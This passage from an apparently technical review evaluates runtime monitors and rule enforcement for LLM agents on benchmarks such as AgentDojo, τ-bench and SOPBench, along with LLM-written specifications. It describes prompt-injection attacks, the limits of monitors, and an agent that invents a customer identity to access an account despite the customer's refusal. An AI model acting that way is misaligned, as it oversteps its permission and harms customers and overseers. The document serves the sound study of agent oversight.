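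They also checked 4,464 runs from τ²-bench, whose usual score ignores the order of events. They turned the benchmark's policies into 37 rules that a program can check using the names, arguments and order of the tool calls. Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain. When they also required that none of the four attempts break a rule, it completed 0% in every domain.

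That zero comes mostly from a minor rule against messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97–99% of the runs that had passed the usual test. Without the rule, the combined scores were 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. Other violations look more serious. In the telephone domain, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of the runs that had passed.

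### Harm that depends on meaning

The five general rules performed poorly on R-Judge, flagging 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of harm in the collection, such as leaked private information or bad advice, which depend on what a text means. A monitor that receives only the type of each tool call cannot distinguish a harmless email from one that reveals someone's medical history.

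This is a real limit, but R-Judge is weaker evidence for it than the detection rate suggests. About 300 of the original 569 records are unsafe, and only 155 of the 569 don't involve prompt injection, so at least 145 of the unsafe records must be injection attacks. Such attacks often lead to a suspicious tool call. Xiao and colleagues also wrote more specific rules based on R-Judge's list of risks. These rules flagged 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of their alarms were correct, so they must have flagged only about 3% of the safe records.

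Rules based on R-Judge's own categories may fit its records better than they would fit new records. Even so, the result shows that a monitor that doesn't interpret meaning can catch most of what the general rules missed. Xiao and colleagues say the harm in the remaining misses does depend on meaning.

TemporalGuard takes another approach to text. According to *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), it treats the conversation itself as a trace, turns each message into propositions and checks them against rules in past-time temporal logic. For the airline, one proposition could be "the customer has just confirmed the cancellation of B". The one-bit monitor for R1 could then use that proposition directly, provided the program had interpreted the message correctly.

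### Old models and missing reactions

Most of these runs come from models that are well out of date. The main AgentDojo results use the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the τ-bench runs use GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The τ²-bench runs use slightly newer models, such as Claude 3.7 and o4-mini. Results vary widely by model. Across the 22 models with undefended AgentDojo runs, the five general rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of benign runs. The GPT-4o figures are therefore not a reliable guide to a current agent, which may resist simple injections and use different tools when an attack does succeed.

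The attacks are fixed as well. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could keep adding attacks aimed at new defences, because a defence that stops one particular attack is easy to build. Replay turns AgentDojo back into a fixed test. The recorded attackers had no reason to look for a way around the known-payee rule, as an attacker who knew about it would.

Replay also cannot show how an agent would react to being blocked. It might ask the user for approval and carry on, give up, or find an equivalent tool. Kekatos and colleagues therefore report only how often their rules raise an alarm, and treat alarms on benign runs as a rough measure of how much useful work a blocking monitor would disrupt. Xiao and colleagues have to assume what happens after a block. They count a blocked attack as stopped, which overstates the protection if the agent would have tried again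 by another route. They also count a blocked benign task as failed, which overstates the disruption if the agent would have recovered.

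## Trials in which the monitor intervenes in an agent's run

Several teams have let monitors intervene in live runs to find out how agents react when a call is blocked. An LLM agent acts on the outside world by writing requests for tool calls, which ordinary software reads and carries out. Before the software runs a tool, the monitor adds the proposed call to the trace and checks the longer trace against its rules. The software runs the tool only if the rules allow the call. If the monitor rejects the agent's request to cancel booking B, the booking still exists.

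The simplest response to a bad call is to block it and return an error. The monitor can also tell the agent which rule the call would break, ask the user for approval, carry out a safer action instead, make the agent plan again, or end the run. Many systems combine these responses. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the agent receives feedback and may retry a fixed number of times, after which the system permanently blocks the call and alerts a person. *PolicyGuide* (2026) removes the unauthorised call and has a second language model write corrective guidance.

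Unlike the programs in classical enforcement theory, an LLM agent reads the monitor's message and may change its plan. A monitor can therefore remind the agent to do the look-up that R2 requires, even if it can't force the agent to do it. Experiments are needed to find out whether reminders and refusals improve the agent's behaviour.

### AgentSpec's rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. Their example concerns an agent that can make bank transfers:

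```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is a proposed transfer, and the exclamation mark means "not". Suppose a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob. The transfer goes ahead if the agent picks her son Bob, but if it picks a new colleague with the same name, AgentSpec pauses the run and asks her to approve or cancel the transfer. AgentSpec can instead stop the run, perform an action chosen in advance, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

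A programmer writes the condition `is_to_family_member` as an ordinary Python function that receives the user's request and the run so far. The rule language has no temporal operators, so for R1 the programmer would need to write a function that searches the run for a confirmation of the same booking. The difficult part of the rule would then be in the Python code.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. The first, which wrote and ran code, received 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 types of risk. It tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, apparently because it leaves out two types of risk for which the agent's 58 programs did not contain the fault. The rules flagged every program that crawled a risky website but only 3 of 25 with a side-channel weakness, which can leak secrets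 indirectly, for example through timing. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs themselves, in place of a user, and judged about one in six harmless.

The second agent controlled a robot that carried out household instructions. Without rules, it completed up to 79% of hazardous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, depending on the category. With rules, it completed none in any of the ten categories, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The third agent, a self-driving system, obeyed traffic law in all eight test situations under rules adapted from earlier work.

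Reading a rule took about 1.4 milliseconds, and checking its conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds. An average run of the code agent lasted 25 seconds, so the added delay is negligible. These figures exclude the time a person takes to answer or a language model takes to reconsider.

Wang and colleagues wrote the code rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set. The results therefore show that AgentSpec can express many useful rules, but they are weak evidence about risks the rule writers did not anticipate. The code trial also did not measure how much legitimate work the rules would block.

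### Agent-C and its compliance theorem

Agent-C has operators for the order of events and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, give it a language with terms such as "before" and "after". In this language, R1 would look roughly like this:

```
Before(cancel(booking = b1), True,
       confirm(booking = b2), b1 == b2)
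```

Every cancellation of b1 must follow a confirmation of b2, where b1 and b2 are the same booking. "True" means the rule has no exceptions. Rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to facts in the database, such as whether an order belongs to the logged-in customer.

Agent-C checks each call as follows:

1. It reads the tool's name and arguments as the language model writes them, and checks that the arguments are of the right type.
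2. It looks up any database facts that the rules need.
3. It translates the rules and the trace, including the proposed call, into first-order logic.
4. It gives the result to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If some continuation of the trace could still satisfy the rules, the software runs the call.
5. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model writes another. After a fixed number of failures, it records an error message for the model to read at the next step.

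The test in step 4 resembles the one an LTL3 monitor uses to decide whether a trace is already a bad prefix. If the developer can access the model's word probabilities, Agent-C returns to the start of the rejected call and has the model choose differently. With a commercial model behind a web service, Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again.

Kamath and colleagues prove that any tool call Agent-C returns keeps a compliant trace compliant. They also prove that every run that ends normally satisfies the rules. The proofs assume that nothing else changes the tools' data during the run. This assumption would fail if, for example, an airline employee altered a booking between the check and the call. The proofs also assume that the solver's answers and the functions that read the database are correct.

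If the agent tries to finish before making a required look-up, Agent-C marks the ending as an error, and the theorem about normal endings doesn't apply. The guarantee therefore covers R1 fully, but for R2 it ensures only that a run without the look-up doesn't count as a success.

User confirmation is a more serious gap. Kamath and colleagues added a tool, `action_confirmed`, that records the user's consent in the trace. As with `confirm_for_deletion` in STAC, a call to this tool does not prove that the user consented, and the theorem holds whether or not they did.

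The trials of Agent-C used the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. In the table, conformance is the share of runs that broke no rule, and utility is the share of runs that broke no rule and completed the task. DynaGuard is a language model that judges the agent's actions against the policy, which is written in English.

| Agent and safeguard | Shop: conformance | Shop: utility | Airline: conformance | Airline: utility |
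|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
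| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

The theorem predicts 100% conformance, so that result mainly confirms that the software works. The utility figures are more informative. Agent-C raised utility for every model in the table, though by less than 5 percentage points for the two commercial ones. Some of the gain for Qwen3-32B comes from how utility is defined, since the unguarded agent got no credit for the 62% of shop runs in which it broke a rule. The figures do not show how many of those runs still reached the right result.

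The comparison with AgentSpec is less reliable because Kamath and colleagues wrote its rules themselves. An AgentSpec condition can be any Python function, so it may have missed some of the violations because of how the team wrote the rules.

For each setting, the Agent-C trials also included 17 tasks in which the user tries to make the agent do something forbidden, such as cancelling another customer's order. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful action in 29% of the shop tasks. With Agent-C, no model completed a harmful action. The slowdown was moderate. On ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B, a run took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C, compared with 333 without a safeguard.

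### Warnings compared with ending the run

The AgentLTL trial by Elkoussy and Perez compares different responses to the same violations. Each task is a procedure built from simple arithmetic tools. For example, the agent may have to fetch a list of numbers, send the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and combine the results with a third. The correct run needs between 2 and 50 tool calls. There were three settings:

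- In the **baseline**, the agent runs freely and AgentLTL scores the finished trace.
- With **block-and-warn**, AgentLTL blocks a violating call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it with the same arguments.
- With **soft-block**, AgentLTL ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

In the last two settings, AgentLTL checks each prefix before the call runs and blocks only calls that would create a bad prefix. Seven models each did 360 runs per setting. The table shows their mean compliance scores, meaning the weighted share of rules satisfied.

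| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised the score for five of the seven models, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the lowest baseline score, gained the most. The two models whose scores fell had started with the highest. Agents could override the warnings but rarely insisted on a blocked call, so the warnings usually had some effect. The paper's text describes soft-block as the worst setting for four models, but according to the scores it was the worst for only three (Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6).

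Ending a run lowers the score partly because AgentLTL counts the remaining steps as missing. That is reasonable for an arithmetic procedure, but in the airline case, ending the conversation before an unconfirmed cancellation might be the best outcome, even though the score would fall. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping halfway through a transaction can itself do harm, for example if the agent has cancelled one flight but not yet booked its replacement.

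Averaged over the seven models, block-and-warn raised compliance by about 9 percentage points but the share of correct answers by only 1.9 points. Compliance and correctness can differ widely even without a monitor. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of baseline runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls.

### Using the compliance score for training

A monitor's score can also help train the agent. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 300 short tasks. The model attempted each task 16 times, and the training made the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The compliance score made up half of the reward, and the correctness of the answer and the similarity of the trace to the reference made up a quarter each.

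On the full set of 360 test tasks, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, the mean compliance score rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1 per task. On short tasks involving the two kinds of procedure left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. They rose from 23.1% to 61.5% on familiar procedures with new tool names, which suggests that the model had not just memorised sequences of names. Its success rate on procedures that combined nested loops with branching stayed at zero.

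The trial used one small model and artificial tools that never fail or return ambiguous results. The reward combined three measures, so it is unclear how much the compliance score alone contributed to the gains. The trained model still broke some rules, so training does not guarantee compliance.

### The "verifier tax"

The most pessimistic results come from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 conversations on τ-bench. In the simplest of three arrangements, the model called tools directly. In the second, the same model took turns as planner, actor and verifier, and the verifier could reject a call and explain why. The third also put the benchmark's safety rules in the verifier's prompt. The verifier was a model judge, not a formal monitor. After three rejections in one turn, the system accepted the last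 proposal, though this happened in only 28 conversations.

For GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant calls. But in most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks without breaking a rule. The table reports all completed tasks and safely completed tasks separately.

| Model and setting | No verifier: completed | No verifier: safely | With verifier and rules: completed | With verifier and rules: safely |
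|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was just as rare without the verifier, so the verifier neither caused the low rates nor improved them much. The measured "tax" is the extra computation. The arrangements with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes.

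Most of the violations involved invented identifiers. In one conversation, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to give identifying details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, which the tool accepted, giving the agent access to an account. It then completed the task and got full marks from τ-bench. No verifier was running in this example, so the agent was getting around the customer's refusal rather than a block. An audit program found invented or unsupported data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop conversations.

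This figure is hard to reconcile with an interception rate of 94.1%. If the verifier had stopped nearly all non-compliant calls, violations should not appear in nearly all conversations. Sah and colleagues also count only three safety rejections for this model in the shop. The verifier probably let most invented identifiers through, and the interception rate mainly describes other faults. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier missing from the earlier trace. A formal monitor could easily check this with a rule of the same form as the one that reports payments to unknown payees.

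They also conclude that agents seldom recover from a block, meaning that they seldom complete the task after at least one intervention. GPT-OSS-20B did so in roughly a fifth of the conversations with an intervention. But these agents seldom succeeded even without one. In the two arrangements with a verifier, the success rate was 21.3% in conversations with no rejection or tool error and 18.7% in those with rejections only. It fell to 7.7% only in conversations with both rejections and tool errors.

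### Whether later trials agree

In other trials, too, agents often failed to turn a blocked action into an acceptable one. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tested five models, agents later carried out only 5.5% of the actions that the monitor had denied. Explaining the missing requirement raised this to 9.1%. Some denied actions should never go ahead, so the ideal rate is below 100%. The explanations also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated fewer hopeless requests. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

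*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In one database task, the unguarded agent continued without finishing the check of its access rights. A blocking monitor prevented this but left the task incomplete. Trusted guidance on permitted alternatives helped some models finish safely.

Enforcement may not always reduce task success. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), small Python programs checked a call's arguments and the database before the call took effect, which improved both safety and task success. The benchmark scored the final state of the database, and a wrong change could make the task impossible to complete. Blocking such a change left the agent able to reach a correct final state. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), the share of safe runs rose from 89.4% to 92.9%, while task completion stayed between 34% and 38%. None of 31 attempts to revise a plan after safety feedback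 led to a different unsafe call, but with so few attempts, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

Agent-C offers the closest comparison because its utility measure, like safe completion, requires both a correct result and no violation. The small model Qwen3-8B reached 42.1% in the shop with Agent-C, while GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B had safe-completion rates of 0.6% and 2.9% with a verifier and rules. Different test conditions probably account for much of this gap. Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate the customer, while Sah and colleagues used the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and limited GPT-OSS-20B to 15 turns. Sah and colleagues also counted every invented identifier as a violation, whereas Agent-C's rules covered only the policies its developers had encoded.

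### Predicting violations

A monitor can act earlier if it estimates how likely a run is to become unsafe. *ProbGuard* (2025) reduces each moment of a recorded run to a state, which is a few true-or-false facts such as whether the stove is on. It learns a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another, from many runs. During a new run, it computes the probability of later reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if this exceeds a threshold. Suppose an airline agent skipped the first look-up in 100 past conversations and later cancelled without a confirmation in 30 of them. With a threshold of 20%, the monitor would intervene at the skipped look-up, before the agent had broken R1.

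*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by household agents by 65%, while the agents completed 80.4% of their tasks. In driving tests, it warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead without false alarms. Its predictions depend on recorded runs from the same setting, so they could become inaccurate with a new agent or a change in customers' requests.

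### Contracts between the agent and its environment

In ContrAgent, the monitor that Xiao and colleagues also ran on recorded traces, each rule is a contract that states what the agent may assume about its environment and what it must then guarantee. For example, a contract could assume that the airline's policy service supplies valid refund limits and require the agent to stay within them. If the service fails, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent. By default it blocks a violating call and reports which step is missing, but a contract can also redirect the call or refer it to a person. Before a session ends, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any outstanding duty, such as the look-up that R2 requires.

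Xiao and colleagues tested this live on SOPBench's seven customer-service domains with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The written procedure permitted some tasks, which the agent was supposed to complete, and forbade others, which the system was supposed to block.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
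| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The language-model checker blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent but also stopped most of the permitted ones. With the procedure in the prompt, success on permitted tasks fell from 87% for the simplest procedures to 18% for those with ten or more conditions, while ContrAgent's success stayed at 77% or above. ContrAgent blocked forbidden tasks just as well with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, stopping 98% of them, compared with 45% when the procedure was only in the prompt.

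Some failures remained. In healthcare, success on permitted tasks fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after receiving ContrAgent's explanation. The contracts were easier to write than they would be for an informal policy because SOPBench's procedures are explicit.

### How certain the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for LLM agents. They rated the certainty of nine main claims with GRADE, a scheme from medicine whose levels are high, moderate, low and very low. They started each claim at "high" and lowered it one level for each of four possible weaknesses: limitations in the studies, conflicting results, a narrow or artificial setting, and imprecise figures. GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at "low", so these ratings are somewhat lenient.

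Seven of the nine claims are rated very low, which means better studies would probably produce substantially different figures. These seven include all three of the review's claims about the monitors in these trials: that runtime enforcement can achieve 100% conformance in closed settings, that ProbGuard can warn of violations without false alarms, and that the verifier tax exists. The two claims rated moderate are about agents' scores on a general safety benchmark and language models' ability to write grammatically valid logical formulas.

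The low ratings are justified for the effect sizes, since each claim rests on one or two studies. They matter less for Agent-C's theorem, which is a mathematical result and needs no repeated trials, although anyone who uses it has to check that its assumptions hold in their setting.

However, the review misstates the verifier tax as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the rate of safe completion). In the verifier tax study's own figures, that rate stayed the same or rose when a verifier with the safety rules was present. The review also lists Agent-C's overhead as not quantified, although Kamath and colleagues report running times. The review's main search ended in May 2026, before the live ContrAgent trial and *LEANGUARD* appeared. Dantas and colleagues found no replications by independent teams at several sites for any of the claims. To raise the ratings, they recommend that several laboratories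 run the same tasks, publish their code and settings, and report confidence intervals.

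## Tests of specifications written by models or learned from data

A monitor checks a system against the rule it is given, even if that rule is wrong. Agent-C's theorem, for example, ensures that tool calls comply with the formulas, but somebody still has to check that the formulas match the airline's policy. Writing rules by hand takes time and some knowledge of logic, so researchers have asked language models to write them or used software that learns them from code and recorded runs.

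The table lists five ways in which the result can fail, with R1, the airline's rule about confirmation, as the example.

| Failure | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | G(cancel(A) → O) | the monitor does not start |
| Wrong meaning | G(confirm(A) → F cancel(A)) | the monitor misses unconfirmed cancellations |
| Symbol tied to the wrong event | cancel(A) stands for cancelling a seat reservation | the monitor ignores cancelled bookings |
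| Trivially true rule | G((cancel(A) ∧ confirm(A)) → O confirm(A)) | the monitor never raises an alarm |
| Missing rule | nobody wrote a rule about confirmation | the monitor never checks for it |

Only invalid syntax is certain to be noticed immediately. In the other four cases the monitor runs normally, and a log without alarms may look like evidence that the system behaved well.

### One sentence, two formulas

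Sometimes the English sentence itself allows two translations. Suppose the airline's policy reads: "Before cancelling a booking, the agent must look it up and get the customer's confirmation." One reading requires both steps in any order:

G(cancel → (O lookup ∧ O confirm))

The other takes "and" to mean "and then", so that the customer confirms after the look-up:

G(cancel → O(confirm ∧ O lookup))

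On the trace "confirm, look up, cancel", the first formula is true because both steps came before the cancellation. The second is false because the customer confirmed before the look-up. If the look-up shows a cancellation fee, an agent that follows only the first formula may get the customer's confirmation before anyone has mentioned the fee.

Both formulas allow "look up, confirm, cancel" and both forbid a cancellation on its own, so a tester who tried only these two traces would not notice the difference.

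Writing a reference formula for a benchmark also means choosing one reading of an ambiguous sentence. VLTL-Bench, a collection of English sentences with reference formulas, includes a sentence of the form "if p holds and q holds next, then r holds in the step after that". Its reference formula begins with "always", although the sentence does not. A translator that applied the rule only to the first step would be marked wrong, even though that reading isn't obviously a mistake.

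### Translation into temporal logic

In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), English, Walker and colleagues built VLTL-Bench because earlier tests left out part of the task. Translators often work in three steps. They replace the phrases that describe events with placeholders, turn the simplified sentence into a formula, and then tie each placeholder to an event that the system can record. Earlier tests mostly measured the second step, where accuracy often exceeded 90%.

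The third step can be hard. In one warehouse example, a robot must take "the long chair" to the loading dock, wait, or look for a "glass for alcoholic beverage". The translator must match these phrases to `bench` and `wine_glass` in the warehouse's records. The table gives the best result for each measure among the methods English and colleagues tested.

| | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
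|---|---|---|---|
| Correct formula, given correct placeholders | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All placeholders tied to the right events | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| Whole translation | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

The last row is puzzling, because a translation with a wrong symbol should count as wrong. In the warehouse, 46.2% of translations passed, although no method matched all the placeholders correctly in more than 13.0% of cases. The scoring probably explains the gap. Each sentence comes with one trace that satisfies it and one that violates it, and the figures for whole translations are almost identical to the share of formulas that gave the right verdict on both traces.

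A faulty formula can pass such a test. Suppose the translator maps the wine glass to `cup`. The formula is still true on the satisfying trace if the robot there only moves the bench, and still false on the violating trace if the robot there does none of the permitted things and doesn't look for a cup. The rate of correct translations may therefore be well below 46.2%.

The perfect scores in the first row also warrant some caution, because all the sentences come from 43 templates. These tests used small language models, such as GPT-4.1-mini, and a current model would probably recognise a bench more often.

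Syntax errors in the formulas a model writes are easier to fix than errors in meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) makes a small language model follow the grammar of LTL and gives it relevant examples. A formula counts as correct if it is logically equivalent to the expected one, even if it is written differently.

| Model | Valid syntax | Correct meaning | Valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B alone | 10.0% | 7.1% | 2.9% |
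| Mistral-7B with all aids | 92.8% | 38.5% | 54.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B alone | 51.4% | 31.4% | 20.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B with its best set of aids | 92.8% | 67.1% | 25.7% |

The aids made both models much more useful, but they also increased the share of formulas that were syntactically valid and wrong. For Mistral-7B, that share rose from about 3% to 54%. An engineer who accepted every valid formula would have accepted fewer wrong ones from the unaided model, because most of its output was invalid.

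*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) therefore reports separate scores for whether a formula has valid syntax, is equivalent to a reference formula, can be satisfied by some trace, and is not trivially true. The last two scores need no reference formula, so they can also be computed for a policy that nobody has translated before.

### Translation into a planning language

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe LLM agents. Their main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the planning language PDDL had the right meaning. A PDDL problem lists objects, their starting state and a goal, and a program called a planner finds the steps that lead to the goal.

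The two figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested language models on three standard planning domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. GPT-4o scored 24.8% without training for the task. Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after such training, the best result of any model tested.

GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL in 96.1% of its answers and described a problem that a planner could solve in 94.4%. About seven in ten answers were solvable but did not match the request, so a planner given one of these would produce a correct plan for the wrong problem.

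Deciding whether two PDDL problems mean the same thing takes some work, because a goal can leave obvious facts unstated. Zuo and colleagues do it in three steps:

1. Turn the starting state and the goal into graphs that connect each fact to the objects it mentions.
2. Add to the goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached.
3. Check whether the graphs of the two problems match once the objects are renamed.

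If the request is just for a tower three blocks high, the method accepts any choice of blocks.

The figures are weaker evidence about monitors than they seem. Many answers failed because the models added object types that the domain did not define, and accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored this fault. The models date from 2024, and a PDDL goal describes a final state, whereas rules like R1 concern the order of events. The gap between solvable and correct answers is more useful, because it shows that a successful run of the planner is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

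Later work has broadened the tests. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) uses 90 goals, more than half of them written by people who had never used PDDL. Half of the goals cannot be expressed in PDDL, so a good translator must recognise when not to answer. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) adds three domains, but it can compare only the structure of the answers in those domains because Planetarium's test of meaning does not cover them.

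### Safety rules written by OpenAI o1

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules, including their Python conditions. For the household robot, they gave o1 ten safety guidelines, a description of the robot's tools, three sample rules and 25 of the 250 hazardous tasks. They tested the rules o1 wrote on the other 225.

The rules had a reported precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Precision normally means the share of alarms that are correct, and recall the share of hazardous tasks that trigger an alarm. By that definition, the rules would miss about 29 of every 100 hazardous tasks. If the misses were independent, a robot given ten hazardous instructions would have only about a 3% chance of being stopped every time. In practice, a faulty rule tends to miss the same hazard repeatedly, so the misses are unlikely to be independent.

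However, the paper may have swapped its precision and recall figures. Elsewhere, it gives 95.56% as the share of hazardous tasks that the rules stopped, which is recall. Wang and colleagues also say they could calculate the 70.96% because the benchmark includes safe versions of the tasks, which are needed to calculate precision but not recall.

| For every 100 hazardous tasks | Missed | False alarms |
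|---|---|---|
| Figures as reported | 29 | 3 |
| Figures swapped | 4 | 39 |

The paper's examples include both kinds of mistake. One rule was meant to stop the robot from misplacing a lit candle, but its code did not check whether the robot was holding one. Another did not classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. As an example of the opposite mistake, o1 turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids into a ban on all pouring, which would prevent the robot from watering a plant.

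The rules o1 wrote for the agent that runs code flagged 87.26% of the risky cases. They missed some because o1 had listed the sensitive files from its examples and left out similar ones. In the driving tests, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight situations, while the rules adapted from earlier work prevented them in all eight. One of o1's rules limited the car's speed in fog or rain only in the fast lane. Another made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres.

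A human reviewer could have quickly corrected several of these rules. Wang and colleagues intend users to review and approve the generated rules, but did not test how many mistakes users would find.

### Models of whole systems

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on writing TLA+ specifications from English descriptions. At best, 26.6% of runs produced valid TLA+, and 8.6% produced a specification that passed the model checker TLC. A specification that asserts nothing can also pass a model checker, so *TLA+-Bench* (2026) counts some passes separately.

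Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, start from a program's source code. Their benchmark covers eleven real systems, from a simple lock in an operating system to ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers. It scores each TLA+ model in four ways:

- **Syntax**: a model that is valid as a whole gets 100%. Otherwise it gets at most 50%, in proportion to the share of its actions that are valid on their own.
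- **Runtime**: the share of the model's actions that TLC can carry out without an error.
- **Conformance**: the share of the program's recorded actions that the model reproduces without a mismatch.
- **Invariants**: the share of the required properties, such as "at most one thread holds the lock", that are true of the model.

SysMoBench's conformance score uses trace validation, which Microsoft had used to find faults in both its ledger software and its model of that software. But SysMoBench treats the program as correct and counts every mismatch as a fault in the model.

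In the 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% on all four measures for the simple lock. For Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol, it was the only one of four language models to reach the conformance test from a plain prompt, scoring 7.7% on that test and 69.2% on invariants. When an agent translated the code statement by statement, the scores rose to 15.4% and 92.3%. The agent's specification satisfied nearly all the invariants expected of Etcd but reproduced less than a sixth of Etcd's recorded actions, so the invariants it satisfied are hardly evidence about the real program.

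Across the benchmark, the models violated 41.9% of the liveness properties but only 8.3% of the safety properties. A model that leaves out much of the program's behaviour can easily satisfy a safety property, because it includes fewer behaviours that could violate it.

The newest scores are in SIGOPS's *Can LLMs Model Real World Systems in TLA+*, a May 2026 article by the team behind the benchmark. Leading language models now score close to 100% on syntax, but average about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants, where Gemini 3.1 had the best score, 81%. The team's own agent, Specula, gets full marks on conformance and invariants for all the current tasks, so the low averages describe language models without an agent's tools. Since the same team built Specula and the benchmark, testing Specula on systems from outside the benchmark would provide stronger evidence.

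The article traces many of the remaining errors to textbooks. In ZooKeeper, each server keeps only the latest vote from every other server. Claude Sonnet's model kept the earlier votes too, as many textbook models do, so it could count two votes from one server. The model also rejected any message from a later election round than its own. The real server updates its round number and then processes the message, which happens in every election.

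To find such errors, the team now cuts each trace into single steps and uses TLC to check whether the model allows each one. This shows which action is wrong, but only for actions that occur in the traces. In one run, a type of lock request had no result because the program never made one. A model that allowed every possible step would also pass, so the conformance score means little without the invariant score.

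### Generated checkers for agent tasks

A specification can also be a program that inspects an agent's finished work. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had language models write such checkers for tasks from several benchmarks. The model received the task and the starting files or database, but not a correct solution or an agent's attempt. Most of the tests used GLM-5.2.

To score the checkers, Zhang and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of the benchmarks' official checkers, using Cohen's κ. This measure corrects for agreement by chance:

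κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

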